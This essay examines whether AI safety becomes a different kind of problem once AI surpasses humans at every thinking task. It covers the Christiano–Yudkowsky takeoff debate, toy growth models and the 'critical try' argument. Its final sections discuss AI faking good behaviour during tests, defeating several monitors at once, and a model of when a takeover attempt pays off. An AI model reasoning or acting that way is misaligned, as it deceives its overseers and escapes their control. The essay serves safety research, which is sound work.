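# Does AI safety become a different kind of problem once AI is smarter than humans in every way?

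## What "smarter than humans in every way" means and what the claim says

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues a goal its makers didn't want. For most of the field's history, researchers could assume that people understood a machine's work better than the machine did. That assumption no longer holds for many tasks, and researchers disagree about whether and how the safety problem would change if it failed for all tasks.

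Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces the difficulty to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure it is the purpose they want. In practice, alignment depends on oversight, which means checking what the system does. Nobody can write out in advance everything a system should and should not do, so people score samples of its behaviour, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After release, people keep watching the system and can retrain it or switch it off. At every stage, someone, or another AI acting for them, has to be able to tell good work from bad.

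### The claim and its four parts

One view is that nothing changes in kind when AI becomes better than people at everything. Holders of this view need not think that AI is safe. They think that whatever danger there is builds up along the way, and that the day on which the last human skill falls is much like the day before it. The view bundles four propositions, any of which could be false while the others are true:

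1. The safety problem stays the same problem. Alignment and oversight get harder as systems improve, but they were getting harder already, and the methods of one year still do some good the next.
2. The economic value of AI keeps growing along its old path, with no leap or bend when the last human task goes.
3. Measures of capability, such as test scores or the length of task a system can finish, carry on as before. Nobody could find the date by looking at the graph.
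4. People find it ever harder to do anything useful. This is the only change that holders of the view expect.

The fourth proposition challenges the first, even though it sounds like a remark about jobs. Judging whether an AI's proof, plan or program is sound is a thinking task, so if people lose their usefulness at every thinking task, they can no longer usefully check the AI's work. Anyone who accepts this and still expects the safety problem to stay as it was has to explain who will do the checking.

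On the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2021, alignment researcher Paul Christiano said the comparison of a misaligned AI with a bad employee was "not that bad". He thought it fit less well when there are many such AIs. He could imagine a world in which "virtually all of the important cognitive work is done by machines", which would leave the employer with a great many bad employees and few good ones to counter them.

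*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano on the blog Overcoming Bias, draws on economics. Economists have long modelled principals, who need something done, and the agents they hire, who may know more and want something else. These models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the principal's losses are still limited and modest. The post gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse when the candidates are smarter, and the author suspects the child does better.

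The example is weaker than it seems here because a real child monarch has regents, rival ministers and a public of adults, all roughly as able as the ministers and with their own reasons to catch one who steals. In Christiano's picture these people are gone, and the child's remaining protection is other machines. That may be enough if AI systems would check one another honestly, but models of hired managers provide little evidence about whether they would.

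OpenAI took the opposite view in 2023, when it set up a team to align superintelligence and framed the task as getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. The commentary *openai launches superalignment taskforce* praised the announcement for explaining that this is "fundamentally different from and harder than" aligning weaker systems. That phrase contains two claims, which people often conflate. Both sides agree that the work gets harder, but they disagree about whether it becomes fundamentally different.

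The word "useful" is also somewhat ambiguous. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from 2021, Christiano expected that many people would keep working out together what they want and how to govern themselves, even after machines had taken over production. He added that this would be almost completely decoupled from productive economic activity. These people would contribute nothing to output, but it would be odd to call their activity useless, since the machines are supposed to serve whatever they decide.

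### What full superiority is, and what it is not

From here on, "full superiority" means that an AI is better than the best humans at every task that can be done by thinking. These tasks include proving theorems, drafting treaties and planning a hospital's night shifts. Working out how to unblock a drain also counts, but physically unblocking it does not. The standard is the best person at each task, so no single human meets it.

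"Better than the best humans" is ambiguous because people use tools, which now include AI. A person who can consult the system under comparison can always do at least as well as the system alone by accepting its answers, so by that standard AI could never be fully superior. The sensible comparison is with people who don't have the system's help. A separate question is how much people contribute when they work with the system, measured by how much worse the joint result would be without them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, expects that contribution to vanish and then turn negative, as the human in a partnership with a sufficiently advanced AI becomes a "useless bottleneck" that somebody or something eventually removes from control, if only implicitly.

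Human-level AI is a different idea from AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and an odd one. Yampolskiy imagines a company unveiling a human-level system. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it can't do either. The makers explain that most people would fail too. Nobody is building a system like that. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that weak AI systems will show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. If so, no actual system will ever be at human level across the board.

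Yampolskiy reserves "artificial general intelligence" for a system that could learn anything learnable, including things no person can learn, such as telling from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. He equates this with superintelligence and concludes that the old argument over how fast AI would rise to overwhelming influence is settled "from definitions" in favour of a sudden rise. But only evidence can settle that argument, because whatever the definition, engineers could still take thirty years to get from a system that matches people to one that learns everything learnable.

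The philosopher Nick Bostrom's superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It overlaps with full superiority without coinciding. Bostrom asks for a wide margin and tolerates a few exceptions; full superiority tolerates none and asks for no margin at all. A system could be vastly better than people at nearly everything and still write worse comic verse, which makes it superintelligent and short of full superiority. A system that edged out the best human at every single task by a whisker would be the reverse case. (Official bodies and companies have definitions of their own, which differ again.)

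Whether AI makes human labour obsolete depends on economics as well as skill. Suppose an AI system takes one hour to draft either a contract or a summary, while a lawyer needs ten hours for the contract and two for the summary. The AI is better at both. But the AI could draft a whole contract in the time it spends on a summary, whereas the lawyer could draft only a fifth of one in the time he spends on a summary. By David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, it therefore makes sense to leave the summaries to the lawyer as long as the AI's hours are scarce.

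*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* works through a similar case with two trading countries, then points out that the principle didn't guarantee that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived. A horse in 1930 could still pull a cart, but the work no longer earned enough to pay for its hay. So whether human labour becomes obsolete depends on how many copies of the AI run, what each costs, and whether robots can do manual work, as well as on who is better at what.

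Being smarter than humans in every way is also different from being able to overpower humanity. Yampolskiy argues that a system can be dangerous without being general if it is superior in a few strategic domains. He does not list them, but breaking into computers, planning and persuasion are natural candidates, and an AI could lead in all of those while lagging behind humans elsewhere. An AI that beats the best individual at every task might still be unable to overpower several billion people who control the electricity supply. Yampolskiy says something similar when he writes that an AI combining all the AI abilities of 2020 would outperform any one person on average, but perhaps not humanity taken as a single agent.

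### Ten skills and ten dates

Machines surpass people at one skill after another. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human competence as a landscape slowly flooded by advancing computers. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. In this picture, full superiority comes when the flood covers the last peak of thinking, which could be much later than the average date at which machines surpass people at a skill.

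A made-up example shows how much the words "in every way" matter. Suppose ten skills cover everything people do by thinking, the best human scores 100 on each, and the AI gains 5 points a year on every skill. It matches the best human at arithmetic in year 1, at chess in year 3 and at translation in year 4. It does so on six more skills in years 6, 8, 9, 11, 13 and 16, and on the last, say conducting a long negotiation, only in year 20.

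| Year | AI's average score | Skills at which people are still better | Joint result if the worst-done skill sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.5 | 7 | 100 |
| 10 | 104.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 15 | 129.5 | 2 | 100 |
| 19 | 149.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 154.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 21 | 159.5 | 0 | 105 |

The average rises by 5 points in year 20, as it does every year. It passed 100 shortly after year 9, when people were still ahead on four skills, and someone who watched only the average would notice nothing unusual in year 20. But from that year on, there is no longer any task that people do better. Both descriptions are correct, and much of the disagreement over whether "something happens" at full superiority comes from some people looking at the average while others look at which tasks people still do better.

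The last column assumes that the product is only as good as its worst part, and that whoever is better at each part does it. For twenty years a person does the negotiating, with a score of 100, so the AI's skill at chess or translation doesn't improve the result. Once the AI becomes better at negotiating, the result starts to rise. The same ten dates therefore produce a straight line on one measure and a bend on the other. Which measure is closer to real work is an empirical question.

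The date also depends heavily on which skills are counted. If we add an eleventh skill in which the AI surpasses humans only in year 40, full superiority comes twenty years later, but the average in year 20 falls only from 154.5 to about 140.5. Anyone who splits tasks finely enough will probably find one that postpones the date. This is a reason to doubt that the date matters much for safety, since an AI will probably be able to do harm before it surpasses humans at the last task on the list.

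### What would count as a change in kind

AI safety becomes a different kind of problem, rather than a harder version of the same one, if a new type of failure appears, a method that used to work stops working, or people lose a chance they once had to correct mistakes. The change can be attributed to AI becoming smarter than humans in every way only if it happens at or near that point. A change years earlier would still be evidence against the view that the problem only gets harder, but it wouldn't support the idea that the last skill in which AI overtakes humans is the one to watch.

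A failure is new only if weaker systems could not have produced it. Suppose a system behaves well for as long as its overseer can correct it, then disables the overseer as soon as it can, with no failed attempts beforehand. A laboratory could stage this with a modest AI and a deliberately weak overseer, even though the failure seems to require a very capable machine. If the behaviour appeared in that test, it would be alarming but not new. Some of the changes that make AI safety a different kind of problem may already have happened. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that AI is in many ways not special among technologies, since unfairness and unintended consequences are old problems. They do find it distinctive that trained systems are opaque and make their own decisions, but both are already true of systems that are worse than people at most things.

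Claims that an oversight method will break down need to distinguish decline from collapse. Oversight has declined if human graders catch 90% of a system's errors one year and 80% the next. It has collapsed if they do no better than chance, or if the system has learned to make the kinds of errors they reward. Researchers who expect a collapse often talk about phase shifts, in which a system starts to represent its knowledge or values in a qualitatively different way, so that tools made for its predecessors no longer work on it. They doubt that anyone can predict when such a shift will come, because "intelligence" and "alignment" are too abstract to give quick, measurable feedback. Sceptics reply that neural networks change how they represent things all the time. They argue that people can study such shifts in harmless systems if they are frequent, and that anyone who expects only one needs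 to explain why it would come at the same time as the danger.

A thought experiment illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Suppose people with an AI assistant can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and a planning system trained on their judgments learns to avoid bad one-day plans. The system then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a ruinous plan that takes years to unfold. The people and their assistant see nothing wrong with the first day and approve it.

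The sceptic asks how the planner gained its new ability. It may have reasoned its way there, experimented on the internet, or learned a rule from short plans that also works for long ones. In each case, the assistant can learn from the same data, and it can even be a second output of the same network, trained to answer questions about a plan's effects. The ruinous plan can go through only if whatever improved the planner did not also improve the assistant, and the story includes no reason for that difference.

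This is a good answer to the vague form of the fear, but it does not cover a system that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue something else later, which may never show in a laboratory. It also leaves out a problem that sceptics themselves raise, which is that a safety method can be fitted too closely to human level. If people do the scoring, the method fails only once the system has surpassed them. A rehearsal with artificially weak overseers ought to expose that failure early, but it is hard to build one in which the model treats the overseer as being as weak as it really is, because language models absorb human standards from the human writing they learn from. The failure would then go unnoticed in the rehearsal and appear at human level. It would presumably appear skill by skill, as the system surpassed its graders in each kind of work, rather than all at once when it surpassed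 people at the tenth skill.

Some researchers expect people to lose the chance to correct mistakes at a single moment, the "critical try", when they first run a system able to overpower humanity. Others find the idea of a single such moment hard to define. In the 2021 session, a questioner asked Christiano whether AI would bring a point of no return before it visibly sped up the world economy. He answered that it depends on how much effort people are assumed to make to turn back. If they make no unusual effort, the point may come before AI altogether, because the outcome was always coming. If they have unprecedented political will, he thought the economy would most likely be growing by more than 100% a year before the chance was gone.

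In the same session he gave his best guess at how AI might drive humanity extinct. In his scenario, watchdogs argue fairly well that things are going wrong, and people fix the obvious problems. The remaining problems are still fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently. Incomprehensible machines are not central to this scenario. If he is right, people could lose the ability to correct mistakes that they still understood quite well.

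Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the loss as spread over many decisions. It considers a period of very fast AI progress in which people face many hard-to-reverse choices in quick succession, including how to handle new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. It argues that people cannot always leave these choices to future AI systems, even well-aligned ones, and should begin preparing now. Some of the choices might have to be made before AI is better than people at everything, while human judgement is still useful.

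## Arguments over whether capability passes human level smoothly

The idea that nothing special happens when AI surpasses humans in every way depends heavily on the claim that AI capability rises through the human range without a jump. Christiano has made the best-known case for that claim, and the best-known case against it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who argued that change would be sudden in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world "takeoff". Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect takeoff to end with machines far more capable than people, but they disagree about what comes just before.

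### The case for smooth progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, put the dispute in a form that economic statistics could settle. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the debate. That is a little under 3% growth a year, whereas a four-year doubling needs about 19% and a one-year doubling 100%. Christiano calls his scenario a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with a more sudden one. In 2021 Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

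Christiano argues that someone can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the real thing, because most technologies combine many small inventions and still work, if less well, when a few are missing. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The arquebus of the fifteenth century did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it fired slowly and missed a lot. The musket and the rifle came later.

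He then argues that a slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would still transform the world, and that somebody would pay for it. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half as much would probably have bought an AI that could radically transform it. Six months of huge profits would have justified the expense. On this argument, the most powerful system would arrive in a world that weaker systems had already changed.

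The level of investment matters because technologies can improve abruptly when few people are working on them. Hardly anyone was working on powered flight when the Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in quick succession. In 2021 Christiano gave a similar explanation for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which far outplayed earlier ones. He said large laboratories had entered a field where one programmer could previously set the record, and he still estimated the jump at only a few years' worth of progress. He expected far too many people to be working on AI as a whole for a similar jump to happen there. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

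In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano also expected that by the time people dropped out of a process altogether, they would be improving its output only modestly, so removing them would change little. This contradicts the last column of the ten-skill table, where the one remaining human skill held everything back until the year AI overtook it. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's account poorly described how cars replaced horses or how people stopped mattering in Go.

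Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) extends the argument to self-improvement and training. He expects AI to improve itself mostly by doing research and development as people do. It would get gradually better at this, and "smart enough to improve itself" would not be a crucial threshold. He also sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require a method to work on a less intelligent system and then carry over, untested, to a much more intelligent one. Developers can keep training as intelligence rises. If he is right, they can also keep adjusting their safety methods along the way, which is much easier than designing a method that has to work across a sudden jump in intelligence.

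In the same list, Christiano, like Yudkowsky, expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" and doubts that any strong technical hurdle sits right around human level. Without such a hurdle, there is less reason to expect either a jump or a pause there. AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. Christiano thinks AI will probably take years to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable, with a real chance that it takes months, so even a smooth takeoff could leave people very little time to respond.

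### When AI takes over its own improvement

One of Christiano's arguments in the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky concerns what happens when AI systems start to drive AI progress. He expected human researchers alone to double the efficiency of AI about once a year. Suppose AI systems add almost nothing to that work at first, then a little more each year. When their contribution equals the humans', just before overtaking it, the field moves about twice as fast as people could manage alone. The next doubling then takes about six months, and the one after that perhaps three.

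If AI could double its own abilities in ten seconds, Christiano asked, why would it have waited until then to overtake people? An earlier system that needed eleven months would already have been ahead of researchers who needed twelve. He compared this to human culture, which in his view overtook biological evolution at roughly the time when the two were equally fast. (Yudkowsky didn't accept the comparison and asked when exactly in prehistory that was.)

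If doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years, so the pattern has to break before then. But the pace doesn't jump when AI overtakes humans, because that doubling, like every other, takes half as long as the one before.

The argument assumes that AI's contribution grows from zero without a gap and that people use the help once it is available. Christiano granted that the second condition could fail. If people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds, he thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely.

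Most of the dispute is about the first condition. Some readers of the exchange compared Yudkowsky's idea of AI to a locomotive with a missing valve. People can push it along at 1 km/h, and once someone fits the valve, it accelerates to 100 km/h without ever cruising at 20. Others replied that real steam engines developed gradually. Savery's and Newcomen's engines were weak, wasteful pumps, and engineers improved them for a long time before any engine could move its own weight.

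### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, if you look hard enough, but he denies that it must have nearly the same effects. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and 10% of the transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining, but it did not have almost the same effect on the world. He thinks Christiano has shown that technology improves in small steps and has then assumed that intelligence and its effects on the world must also grow in small steps.

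Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of our impact. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made the animals only somewhat cleverer, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

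Natural selection shaped human brains for making hand axes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains can also do metallurgy and nuclear physics. Evolution adds not too many genes at a time, so Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design can produce a huge range of abilities at once. If such a change is possible for brains, AI developers might stumble on something like it.

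His second argument concerns processes in which each step's output drives the next. In a nuclear chain reaction, each generation of neutrons releases the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number that each neutron produces. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 initial neutrons would dwindle to essentially none if the factor were 0.999, but grow to about 22 million if it were 1.001. If AI systems that improve AI behave like this, a tiny improvement could separate systems whose progress dies out from systems that keep improving. Christiano had written that mediocre self-improvers would come before great ones. Yudkowsky replied that they might come only a month or an hour before.

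He also said that physics is continuous but does not always produce things that look smooth to people. The 2022 essay illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Anyone with the right measure could see afterwards that the rate of progress had never changed, but few people would have had that measure at the time.

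Finally, Yudkowsky doubts that economic growth would give much warning even if capability rose smoothly, because regulators and other institutions delay much useful technology. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay came afterwards. An AI might be able to drive cars well years before it was allowed to, but an AI trying to seize power wouldn't wait for permission. This is a good objection to using world output as the measure, but it does not show that capability itself will jump. Whether anything special happens at full superiority depends on capability.

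### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano admits that the primate case seems to count against his view. In *Takeoff speeds*, he replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, which overlaps only slightly with being good at technology or science. Small changes that would have made them much better engineers could therefore go unused for a long time. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make useful systems. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will look for it and adopt it early, while the rest of the system is still weak.

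The 2022 essay compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. An outsider might think the company had suddenly become far more capable, but such a jump could only happen at a company that hadn't cared about sales before.

The answer weakens the analogy considerably, and the essay's author was convinced that the primate case deserves little weight. But it explains only why evolution might have missed an easy improvement for so long. Developers who badly want such an improvement can also miss it if nobody knows where to look. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had shown the two cases to be different and then returned to assuming smoothness without deriving it for AI. The existence of humans shows that a design with very broad abilities is possible and that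 a modest change to a narrower design can produce one, but not how likely engineers are to reach such a design in one step.

The primate argument can also be made within our own species. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size, yet he was vastly better at technical work than the average person. Evolution was closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees, so Christiano's answer helps less here, as he acknowledged. The example suggests that even the human range may take little to cross, although people at its two ends differ greatly in what they can accomplish. That fits Christiano's view that little time separates weak AI from very strong AI, and it makes the prospect of smooth progress less reassuring.

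The chain reaction also supports Yudkowsky's view less than it first appears to. His example contrasts reactions that die out with reactions that run away, but human researchers would keep adding new ideas to AI research whether or not the machines could sustain it alone. Suppose every human improvement leads to half an improvement by AI, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The total is then twice what people achieved by themselves. If each improvement leads to 0.9 of another, the total is ten times what they achieved, and at 0.99 it is a hundred times. Research would therefore speed up enormously before the factor reached the critical point of 1, and this would give warning unless a single new system took the factor from, say, 0.5 to above 1. So Yudkowsky's argument still requires a jump in AI's ability to do research, and the two sides already disagreed about whether to expect one.

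### A simple growth equation

A little mathematics shows how far smooth causes can go towards a sharp effect. One reader of the 2021 exchange suggested an equation in which people improve AI at a constant rate and AI adds an amount proportional to its own ability. Progress then starts as a straight line and gradually turns into exponential growth. Christiano replied that he expected something steeper, so it makes sense to let AI's contribution grow with the square of its ability:

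dA/dt = H + rA²

Here A is the AI's score, H is the points people add per year, and r is the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research. In the ten-skill example, people add 5 points a year, and the AI overtakes them at the last skill when it has gained 100 points. If A starts at 0 and r is 0.002, the score after 5 years is 27, barely above the 25 that people would have reached alone. It is 78 after 10 years and 705 after 15. At 15.7 years it becomes infinite, so some limit left out of the equation must take over before then.

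The equation has no jumps. The two contributions become equal at a score of 50 in year 7.9, halfway to the time when the curve goes vertical. Progress is then running at 10 points a year, twice the human rate. This illustrates Christiano's claim about timescales. Someone who looked at the whole curve years later would probably say progress had exploded around year 14.

The number 100 appears nowhere in the equation, so nothing in particular happens when the score reaches it. Changing only the strength of the feedback moves the steep part of the curve to either side of full superiority:

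| Feedback strength r | Year when AI and people contribute equally | Year of full superiority | Points per year at full superiority | Year when the curve goes vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 10 | 31.4 |
| 0.002 | 7.9 | 11.1 | 25 | 15.7 |
| 0.008 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 85 | 7.9 |

In the bottom row, AI research is already moving at 17 times the human rate when AI surpasses humans at the last remaining skill. In the top row, it is moving at twice the human rate at that point, and the explosion is more than 15 years away. The feedback depends on AI's ability to do AI research, not on whether AI is better than people at unrelated skills such as writing comic verse.

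Changing one assumption gives Yudkowsky's picture. Suppose AI contributes nothing to its own improvement until some missing piece is in place, at a score of 90. People raise the score by 5 points a year for 18 years. The pace then jumps to 21 points a year, and the last ten points before full superiority take about five months instead of two years. Progress in this case is discontinuous, and Christiano's argument about timescales fails because AI never goes through a stage of contributing only a little.

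But the break comes close to full superiority only because the missing piece was placed at 90. If it were placed at 40, the break would come in year 8, and if it were placed at 200, the break would come in year 40, two decades after AI surpassed people at the last human skill. Yudkowsky doesn't tie the break to the last skill. He has said that the level at which runaway improvement becomes nearly certain should not be very far above the human level and may be below it. His benchmark is a von Neumann who can think at high speed, read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself. So the two men disagree about whether there is a threshold, but neither gives a reason to expect one when AI becomes better than people at everything.

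The equation makes one assumption that favours the gradual view. It adds human and machine contributions together, so either can make up for the other. If the rest of AI research had to wait for a step that only people could do, progress could speed up sharply once AI learned to do that step.

### Whether events have favoured either side

Since 2025, researchers who expect a gradual handover have tried to estimate how long it would last. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) gives two reasons why it could not be instant. AI will take over research tasks a few at a time, and every round of improvement involves delays, such as about three months to train a leading model and years to build a new chip factory. The handover should therefore be fastest in software, slower in chip design and slowest in chip production.

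Forethought is much less sure about the size of the change. Leading laboratories have a few hundred people working on software research, and AI could supply the equivalent of millions. Estimates of the resulting speed-up range from 2 to 20 times, but Forethought calls them very speculative. The low end matches Christiano's guess. A twentyfold speed-up over a few months would be continuous on a graph but feel like a jump to almost everyone. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* likewise gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if progress has no sudden kinks.

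AI 2027, a forecasting project that describes how AI might surpass people within a few years, also has AI research speeding up gradually. But its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates the speed-up at a series of capability milestones and fills in the values between them. The forecast therefore assumes that progress between milestones is smooth, and can't be used as evidence that it is.

Gradualists also point to AI's progress in programming. By their account, Yudkowsky's older writing suggested that AI would have a special advantage at programming, because people evolved no brain region for code as they did for vision. AI might then have become superb at improving AI while still poor at most other things. Instead, its programming ability has improved much as its other abilities have, and gradualists expect them all to pass human level at about the same time. This seems like real evidence for their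 view, although it bears on only one of the routes to a sudden takeoff.

Yudkowsky's side can accept most of what has happened so far, because *The Problem* predicted that weak systems would have uneven skills. Some participants in the old debate now argue online that takeoff has already begun, because AI that isn't fully general is making programmers and mathematicians more productive. They say almost nobody had modelled takeoff this way. Others reply that this is close to what Christiano described, since he expected weaker AI to change the world before very powerful AI arrived.

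The predictions from 2021 don't settle the matter either. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out bad and get steadily better. He guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano objected that someone who predicts so little can't later claim that events proved him right. That is fair, but for the same reason, steady progress in coding tools doesn't count for much against Yudkowsky.

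Their disagreement about investment came closer to being testable. Christiano expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before the most dangerous systems arrived, and Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has since risen a long way toward the level Christiano expected. This counts in his favour, but mainly on how markets and regulators treat AI, since investment could be heavy even if AI still lacks a piece that nobody has found.

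Christiano also thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and he proposed a bet on it. He pointed out that the bet was flawed because Yudkowsky couldn't win it until the world ended. Yudkowsky thought growth that fast would be hard to reach, but he agreed that if AI clearly caused it, it would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.

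## Arguments that danger could jump even if capability does not

Yudkowsky's central argument about AI risk doesn't need a sudden jump in capability. A system could improve by the same small amount every month, and there would still be a first month in which it could overpower humanity if it tried. Until then, people who discover that an AI is pursuing the wrong goal can retrain it or switch it off. After that, they may not survive the discovery. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022 in a long list of reasons to expect disaster, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation he co-founded. It also published *The Problem*.)

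### The critical try

The argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will eventually run an AI system that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. If that system is misaligned, people won't get a chance to correct it.
3. So people can test their alignment methods only on systems that could not win, and must then rely on those methods with a system that could.
4. The two kinds of system differ in ways that matter for alignment.
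5. Methods that worked on the first kind will probably fail at the first attempt on the second.

The conclusion is that the first system able to overpower humanity will probably do so, unless people come to understand AI far better than they do now. The first three premises show only that there is a critical try. Showing that people will probably fail it also requires the last two, and most of the disagreement is about those two.

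Yudkowsky thinks practically all of the danger comes from having only one try. He believes that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which of their ideas worked. He also expects a deadline, because he thinks five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that there is a critical try but complains that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that people can learn nothing about alignment beforehand. Researchers can already make progress by trial and error on small-scale models of alignment failures, on theoretical questions, and on standards for understanding a network's inner workings that they can't yet meet. Christiano worries that nothing forces them to. A company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so it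 can carry on until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has less effect on the scientific one.

Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. He doubts that it will be the right information, partly because an AI may at some point start to behave well just to fool its developers. He guesses that about half of the other alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after this one. Tests may never reveal those later problems, because systems would already be faking good behaviour.

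Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can go on to study those too. Where deception comes in the order of problems therefore shouldn't change the overall odds much. This is a good reply for problems that appear while systems are still weak, but it doesn't cover a problem that appears only when an AI really has the option of replacing its makers. MIRI's list treats that kind of problem separately.

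### Whether the critical try resembles earlier tests

In the comments on *The Problem* in 2025, Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However much its owners learn from the baby dragon, and whether it matures in a day or a decade, those lessons have to carry over to an adult that could burn the city down. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that nobody can avoid all risk here. But he pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A difference between two situations doesn't show that a method will fail in the second one unless you can say why that difference matters.

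Yudkowsky replied with an example, using made-up numbers, in which 24 things change between the systems people can safely study and the systems that could kill them. Twelve of the changes appear early on their own, and researchers foresee another six and produce them deliberately in the lab. The remaining six are surprises. If two-thirds of the researchers' solutions still work after those surprises and one-third fail, he said, everyone dies. Shlegeris didn't see why so many things would change, since machine learning doesn't normally have many massive discontinuities.

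Another commenter objected that safety measures can back one another up. If one of several monitors catches an AI planning something harmful, people can shut the AI down even though the other monitors missed it. A single measure with a two-thirds chance of coping with each surprise gets through all six only about 9% of the time. If people have three such measures and need only one of them to work each time, they get through all six about 80% of the time. But the 80% figure assumes that the measures fail independently. An AI trying to defeat all three would tend to make them fail together, which would push the odds back towards 9%.

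Whether the AI is working against its overseers is therefore crucial, and Shlegeris agreed that this is the main reason to find the situation scary. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, focuses on the AI's options. It divides history into a "Before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and an "After", when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. The book's online supplement compares testing an AI in the "Before" period to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a good dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out.

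One commenter on *The Problem* compared AI to a satellite with a test mode and a launch mode that run substantially different code. Engineers can use only the test mode on the ground and only the launch mode in space. Most machines, such as a car in a crash test, can't tell whether they are being tested, but an AI might. Researchers can try to trick it with fake opportunities to seize power, but the commenter doubted that they could make these realistic enough.

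*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Barak, 2025) rejects the picture of a single test followed by a single catastrophe. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects many AI systems to start as interns and rise to manage teams, and perhaps to run a town and then a province. He finds it very unlikely that secretly hostile systems could hide their hostility perfectly for years while still making mistakes at everything else. If humanity fails, he thinks it will be because people had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

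A reader of Barak's essay described how smooth progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of seizing power rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and the AI behaves perfectly until the estimate reaches 23%, when it acts. A careful company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. The company would learn that its AI was dangerous, but only by taking an 18% risk of losing control.

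An AI with more to lose needs a better chance of success before a takeover attempt is worthwhile. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one 0, and continued good behaviour v, it does best to act when its chance of success is greater than v. An AI that gets only 5% of what it wants under human control should act as soon as its chance passes 5%. Its first attempt would probably fail and serve as a warning. An AI that gets 90% of what it wants, or expects its chances to keep improving, should wait until it is nearly certain to win. Warnings would therefore come mainly from AIs that are badly off or impatient, and the most dangerous systems might give none.

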